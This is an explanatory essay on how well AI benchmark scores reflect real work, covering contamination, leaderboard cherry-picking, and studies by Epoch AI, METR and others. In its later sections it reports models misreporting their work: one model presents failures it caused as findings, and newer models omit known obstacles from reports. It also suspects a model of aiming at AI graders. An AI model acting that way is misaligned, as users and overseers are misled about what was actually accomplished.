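Disguising a project with strange names might make it harder to understand, whether or not a model has seen it. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, whereas its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the same proportional drop on the new tasks would have meant just four or five fewer solved, a difference that could be due to chance.

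Some of the lost points also reflect useful knowledge. A programmer who knows Django well can find a bug in it faster, and a model's familiarity with Django will help users who work with it. The disguise removes this advantage along with any memory of the answers. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore probably overstates how much these models gained from recalling particular solutions. (It could miss some recall too, if a model recognised a task despite the disguise.)

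Some tasks included the answer, so a model could solve them without having seen the test in training. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of 251 patches that an older GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench tasks. In about a third of the cases, the bug report already contained the complete solution.

### When practice becomes learning

People learn by practicing on similar problems, so a higher score after practice isn't necessarily misleading. That depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the problems practiced. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split several benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half. Some copies were exact, and others posed the same kind of problem in a different form. They then tested Olmo on both halves and on a related benchmark.

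| Benchmark and accuracy before training | Copies | Half with copies | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, reasoning about stories: 66.0% | Exact | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| | Altered | 85.7% to 87.5% | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3% to 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles: 36.9% | Exact | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| | Altered | 28.0% to 39.2% | 28.4% to 36.8% | 50.1%, 49.3% to 50.7% |
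| MBPP, Python exercises: 46.4% | Exact | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| | Altered | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, Olmo improved by about 20 points even on stories it had seen no copies of. It hadn't memorised those answers, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of item. Spiesberger and colleagues call the learning shallow because Olmo's score did not improve on the related benchmark, a set of detective stories. But Olmo scored close to chance on those stories before and after training, so they may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. Olmo also trained on worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and may have learned better methods from them.

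The altered MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, by almost 12 points. This looks like ordinary learning, since the gain carried over to different exercises. Exact copies helped Olmo mainly on the exercises it had seen. On ZebraLogic, altered copies hardly helped and sometimes lowered the score.

In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items than versions trained without the copies. But the rate of four copies per 10,000 examples is an estimate for MBPP, whose Python exercises are far more common than MuSR's stories. The experiment shows that reworded items can raise scores a lot. It doesn't show that this has happened on MuSR, and the researchers had found no natural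 duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

There is also good evidence that models keep much of their benchmark performance on new items. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6% on the new arithmetic problems, but it still solved more than half of them. In Chen and colleagues' study, the four models kept between 75% and 92% of their scores when the projects were disguised. Contamination can easily explain a small lead, but not most of the progress that models have made.

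### Picking the best private version

A company can raise its published score without any leak by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned.

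The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names to measure the role of luck. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with the same standard error, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

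LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. That estimate is compatible with the 22 points, because more votes make each score less noisy. LMArena also points out that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, and that any company may test private versions if there is capacity.

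It makes a stronger case about the simulation that Singh and colleagues used to estimate the benefit of private testing. The result depends on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers had to assume. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like most. Two different versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena approves of companies using its site to find their best model. But the best version for Arena voters may not be the best for other users, and a rival that submits only one version can't pick the higher scorer. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address this cherry-picking.

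Companies can also train their models on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues found that this raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

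LMArena announced that it would explain more clearly how it retires models from the voting and label the retired ones. It would also state explicitly that every company may test several versions of a model. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

### What protection costs

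The obvious defence is to keep the items private, but private tests can still saturate and are harder to check. Outsiders can confirm that the tests SWE-bench Verified hides from models are unfair, because those tests are public, but they would have to trust the owner of a private test. Testing a company's models also means sending the questions to its servers, where they could leak. Zhang and colleagues kept some spare problems in case that happened, and committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 or once several open models had nearly mastered it. Good items are also expensive to write, and Zhang's team started with 2,108 problems to get their final 1,205.

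For public tests, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find a test in their training data and remove it. Both work only if people cooperate. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave out the marker.

Tests with dated items need a constant supply of new ones, and the supply can be small. Chen and colleagues used 110 recent tasks, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 5 points. That many tasks is enough to detect severe contamination, but not to show whether a two-point lead is real. Scores from different months may also not be comparable, because the items have changed.

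Regenerating a test can produce endless variations, but someone has to check that each is still fair. Disguising the coding projects also made the tests more expensive to run, because the models took 62% to 116% more steps. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest an easier precaution: reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. If a model improves on both, the gain is more likely to be real. This helps only if the second benchmark is easy enough for the model to score well above chance and the company hasn't trained for that one too.

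## Do benchmark leaders also lead on real work?

Evaluators can also avoid leaked questions and saturated tests by taking tasks from paid jobs and grading the results as an employer or client would. This is slow and expensive, but it is the most direct check on whether the model with the best benchmark scores also does the best work.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do and publishes the results in a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

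In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Epoch graded the results by hand, using rubrics based on what it expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Hong found that in the November round Fable met 82% of the rubric on average and Astra only 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

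A 17-point gap is large, but 11 tasks is a small sample. Suppose November's set also had 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and luck could not be ruled out.

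### Why 65% is still a failed task

Hong and colleagues give two reasons not to read 65% as "two thirds of the way to doing the job". The items a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these results if an employee had submitted them.

One task involved running a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that the tested models couldn't return any answer in 22% of the runs. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

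A rubric for such a task might have 20 items, covering things such as the choice of question, the code, the charts and the write-up. Astra might fail only two or three of them because of its mistake. But the report's main finding would be false, and a reader who trusted it would be worse off than with no report.

The failure in graphic design was milder. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it made a chart so crowded that the point was hard to find. Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart for the same task. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In November, Hong found that on research tasks they recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important results.

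A model can lead AA-Briefcase while fully completing very few of its tasks. The 91 tasks come from simulated office projects, with the necessary facts scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Artificial Analysis marks each requirement as passed or failed. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

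A model's draft can save time even if it fails the task. If a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and checking and repairing the draft takes eight, the draft saves two hours. If checking takes two hours and repairs take nine, writing the report from scratch would have been an hour faster. The rubric score doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how long the missing 35% takes to fix.

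### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Much of the rejected work was below a professional standard, and much of the rest was incomplete.

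Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Automation rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Mid-2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. Part of the rise between launch and mid-2026 may be due to the better agent software the Center gave the newer models.

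Epoch's benchmark index predicted the order of these models on freelance projects well. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169 on the index in October and did about equally well on the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026) and completed about twice as many projects. But nobody could have predicted from a 5-point lead that the success rate would double.

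GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, also compares models with professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. Experienced people in each occupation compare the model's document, spreadsheet or slides with an expert's, without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than the expert's in 38.8% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects.

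Both tests use real work and compare the model's result with a professional's, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks. A typical GDPval task takes an expert about a day and comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects tend to take several days and often require video, sound or 3D models, where one broken file can ruin the result. Epoch AI concluded in a February 2026 review that models that improve on tests of economically valuable work should also become more useful, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

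OpenAI reported that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. It has since moved to an internal second version of the test, which Mowshowitz lists among the launch graphs for GPT-6.2. Outsiders can't rerun an internal test, so its results deserve less weight than the original's.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In software, the people who look after a project decide which patches to merge, or add to it. SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. METR, a non-profit group that measures the abilities of AI models, examined how often the two agree in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed patch.)

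Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which shows how strict or changeable such judgements are, so METR adjusted the models' merge rates upward. A raw rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't properly solve the problem. A human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, whereas the models had one attempt. The study therefore shows that test pass rates overstate how much finished work a model delivers, but it doesn't show that the rejected patches couldn't have been fixed.

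Cognition designed FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, to apply the maintainer's standard. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on it in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the stricter grading can't explain the whole gap. But a buyer who saw only the SWE-bench Verified score would think models had almost no room to improve at fixing bugs.

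### Does AI make developers faster?

Most people use a model as an assistant, so what they want to know is how much better they do with it than without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this difference utility and write it as:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

*C* is a set of measurements of what a person can do, such as how fast they work, how good the work is and how much they remember later. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they started using the AI, which shows whether their skills have grown or decayed. It can also mean how they do without the AI at the same point in time, which shows how much it is helping now.

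In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure the immediate effect of AI tools on developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%.

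These models scored well on coding benchmarks for their time, so the trial is a clear case of high scores without a benefit to the user. However, the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the models were far weaker than today's.

METR repeated the experiment with more developers and newer tools, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have changed how long either group took.

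The bigger problem was that 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thought the true saving was likely larger than it had measured and decided to redesign the experiment. As models improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, which will make this kind of comparison harder to run.

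### The case of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness. Mowshowitz also reports that it scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%, and came first on TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments. He warns that the TasteVal result might involve some leakage. If benchmark leaders also led on real work, Astra should have been one of the two best models to work with.

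| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62 at xhigh | 62 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| GDPx, tasks from 11 specialist fields | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Epoch AI's own work, share of rubric met | 82% | 65% |

Most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative. He describes the model as highly intelligent but unwise. It can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and it often does more than it was asked to do. Users also complained about its explanations. Mowshowitz still considers it very useful to people who can set up a task so that it needs little judgement.

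He suspects that Astra is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This would help explain why a model could do well on tests graded by AI models but worse when Epoch's staff graded its work by hand. It can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, because a program, not an AI grader, scores those games by counting levels and actions.

In OpenAI's own safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the document in which OpenAI reported these results.

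In coding, for example, an agent might fail to get one part of a program working, leave it out and report that the job is finished. A benchmark that checks only the program marks the task as failed whether or not the agent discloses the missing part. But a user who isn't told may take weeks to discover a problem they could have dealt with in minutes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at launch that the models needed to become more pleasant to work with and promised to prioritize this in the next releases.

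The best evidence for Astra comes from GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm worked with 14 specialist partners to create its 206 tasks, which cover fields where it expects frontier models to be most valuable, such as law and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second. They argue that complaints on social media reflect how pleasant a model is rather than how capable it is, and that most of the people complaining don't work on problems hard enough to need the extra capability.

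Astra's lead is only 2.9 points, or about six tasks. If each task counted as simply right or wrong, and the two models had taken separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.8 points. (Because they took the same tasks, the real figure is probably somewhat lower.)

A large part of the lead may also come from a single field. On the alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%. If the 11 fields count equally, this gap accounts for about 2.6 points of the 2.9-point lead. According to SemiAnalysis, much of Astra's gain there came from healthcare and insurance tasks, on which it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. That behaviour is valuable, though it seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's view that the model is badly aligned.

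Safety filters complicate the comparison further, because both companies' models sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI also leads this ranking, so its first place doesn't depend only on the alignment tasks.

Price also favours Astra. In most of OpenAI's launch graphs, Astra and Sol match the Claude models' scores at a much lower cost. OpenAI chose those graphs, but Kan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models gave the best results for the money on GDPx at nearly every price.

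The complaints are a selected sample, because people annoyed by a new model have more reason to post about it than satisfied users do, and a commentator then chooses which posts to quote. Some early users may also have been applying habits that suited an older model. Impressions like these can be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged whether AI had saved them time, even after they had done the work.

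But evidence beyond those posts supports the main complaint. Kan and colleagues, who defend Astra's abilities, call OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with" and say Astra is bad at software engineering. Altman acknowledged the problem despite having every reason to play it down. Epoch's staff graded finished work against a written standard, rather than relying on first impressions, and found Astra well behind Fable.

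These results suggest that Astra's high scores reflect real ability that many users have trouble getting at. Someone with a hard, well-specified problem and a reliable way to check the answer may do best with Astra, particularly if cost matters. Fable would probably be better for someone who delegates loosely described work and relies on the model's report of how it went. The two models' equal scores on the Intelligence Index don't show this difference.

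### Are the tests of real work any better?

Tests of real work have weaknesses of their own, starting with how people grade them:

| Test | Who graded | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI, by hand | What Epoch expects of an employee |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | The work a client paid a professional for |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | An expert's work on the same task |
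| METR's merge study | Maintainers of the projects | Whether they would merge the patch |

All four depend on human judgement. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a February 2026 forerunner of the Automation Reports, calls its own approach subjective. Another research group might care less about clean charts and more about original ideas, which could shrink or widen Fable's lead. METR addressed this by having the same people grade human work too, which at least shows how strict the graders are. Any test of this kind could usefully do the same.

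Replacing the human graders with models would make the tests cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model grader with that bias would pass work that an employer would reject. Running the models can be expensive too. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 4 cents.

The tests also cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks for AI agents to an official list of 923 American occupations. Only 208 had even one task with at least five benchmark prompts, including 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but just 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that more benchmarks are needed, and its list leaves out saturated and private ones, but the imbalance between fields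 is too large for that to explain. A result from Epoch or from open-source software may not apply in a hospital or a school.

A more fundamental objection is that ordinary benchmarks have correctly indicated the direction of progress. In 2025, models already scored above 80% on graduate-level science questions, but the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, the best agent could complete 41.3%, so the useful work followed the high scores.

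This is good evidence that large gains on benchmarks eventually show up in real work, but the delay is harder to predict. In the February study, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate three of his own tasks, and the models failed at all of them. Hong and colleagues recall that he expected AI to succeed at them by the end of the decade, which is a wide range for an employer planning next year's hiring. A general trend is also little help in choosing between two leading models with nearly equal scores.

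Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step of its daily work. No model met the standard on any remaining task, but that is partly because the task a model could do had been removed. The effect on the average is small. If the charting task had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%.

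Fable 5.1's success on the charting task is narrow. It can draw a basic chart well enough to replace a person, but when it had to decide what a graphic should show, the result was too cluttered to use.
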